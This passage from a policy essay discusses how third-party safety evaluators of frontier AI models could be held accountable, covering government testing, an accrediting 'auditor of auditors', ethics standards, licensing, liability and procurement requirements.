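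Developers could also insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if developers shared liability for each other's catastrophic failures, they would have a reason to monitor one another. They would understand the technology better than any insurance company. But they would want to keep their secrets from the competitors monitoring them, so they would probably still need outside evaluators.

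#### Government testing

A government does not have to win contracts from developers, and it can pass a law to get access to their models. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could test models before release and block those that are too dangerous.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, objects that there is no agreed way to test for several of the most serious risks. The framework would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to test. Those companies could steer CAISI towards tests they expect to pass. According to Brundage and colleagues, CAISI also has far fewer technical staff and far less money than Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100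 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Private evaluators also lack agreed methods, so this is a weak reason to prefer them. A government can consult companies about a test and still keep the final questions secret. The shortage of staff is harder to overcome, but a small agency does not have to test everything itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If it did this at random and without warning, verifiers would face something like Gujarat's back-checks. The department would need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad assessment, which the FAA did not always have when overseeing Boeing.

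### An auditor of auditors

An inspector needs the right to see an evaluator's files, the skill to understand them and a standard to judge them by. No outside body currently inspects AI safety evaluators in this way. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit evaluators, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw accreditation for serious breaches. A government would approve its standards, but the body could pay its staff more than a government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for the same people.

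One suggested method is to have a second evaluator repeat an audit with the same access. This would reveal far more than a checklist, but developers already worry about how many outsiders see their secrets. Inspectors would also need to see what a developer had redacted to tell whether the published conclusion was fair.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, explain why a permanent body would be more useful than a fixed standard. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and became able to interpret and create images, so an audit standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the product could do. They also want audits to cover how a company develops a system, because some faults can't be seen in the finished product. They think standards written by the industry lack credibility.

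An independent board can lose its independence, as the recent changes at the PCAOB suggest. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove board members, and that many seats be reserved for people from outside both AI and auditing. This would make it harder for one government or industry to control the board, but setting up the board would also be more difficult, because each government would have to trust people chosen by the others with secrets about its most valuable companies.

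Until a law creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues want donors, investors, insurers and AI companies to pay for public reviews of evaluators' work. A review could check whether two evaluators with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. The review would be less convincing if most of its funding came from the companies whose evaluators it covered.

### Rules without a single profession

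AI evaluators include computer scientists, biologists, accountants and former employees of AI companies. They may never form one profession, but they could still have common rules. IESBA faced a similar problem with sustainability reports, which cover matters such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. Accountants check some of these reports, and engineering and certification firms check others.

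In January 2025, IESBA published ethics standards that apply to anyone who does this work. They cover reports that companies publish for investors and others, or that the law requires. The rules on independence closely follow those for financial audits, including the limits on investments, fees and other services. So an engineer who checks a company's emissions would have much the same duties as an accountant who checks its profits.

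IESBA cannot discipline the engineer, so it relies on others to require its standards. A government can do this by law, or a body that accredits certification firms can make the standards a condition of accreditation. A standard for AI evaluators could work the same way and apply to anyone who publishes an assessment for others to rely on, including a biologist unfamiliar with IESBA.

The precedent is promising, but its main rules apply only to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so nobody knows yet how well firms outside accountancy will follow them. Sustainability assurance also has thousands of potential clients and many firms that already answer to an accreditation body or professional regulator, whereas AI evaluation has few clients and most of its best-known evaluators have no such overseer.

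### Making the loss of accreditation matter

Expelling an AI evaluator from a professional body would not stop anyone from hiring it. A developer that found the body's other members too strict might even prefer an expelled evaluator. Shea Brown, who tests AI systems, told Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" (*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*). Accreditation would help with that, but only for clients who want a good evaluator rather than a lenient one.

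Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of accreditation, with extra certificates for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could do limited technical work. This would let university researchers join audits without first spending years qualifying, and might reduce the field's dependence on former employees of developers.

Legal recognition would do most to make accreditation worth keeping. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers could meet their legal duty only by hiring a licensed verifier. The Commerce Department would revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence from the industry. It would also revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had recommended adequate corrections and the developer had ignored them. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business. But dangerous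 failures may be rare, and a verifier could approve careless developers for years before one of them had an accident.

Liability is another way to punish bad evaluations, but the bill would almost eliminate it. A licensed verifier could not be sued for a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except over a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, evaluators have far less money than developers, so fear of a lawsuit could lead them to refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. They recommend narrower protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice, and warn against a gap in which nobody is liable. That seems better than the bill's version, which would protect even a careless verifier.

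Governments could also refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces unless an accredited evaluator had audited the developer. This would need no new regulator, and most large developers want public contracts, but it would not affect a developer that sells nothing to governments. Insurers could require the same audit before covering a developer or a business that uses its models.

In the White House accord, companies promise to hire auditors, but the accord has no such requirement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator that no accreditation body would approve.
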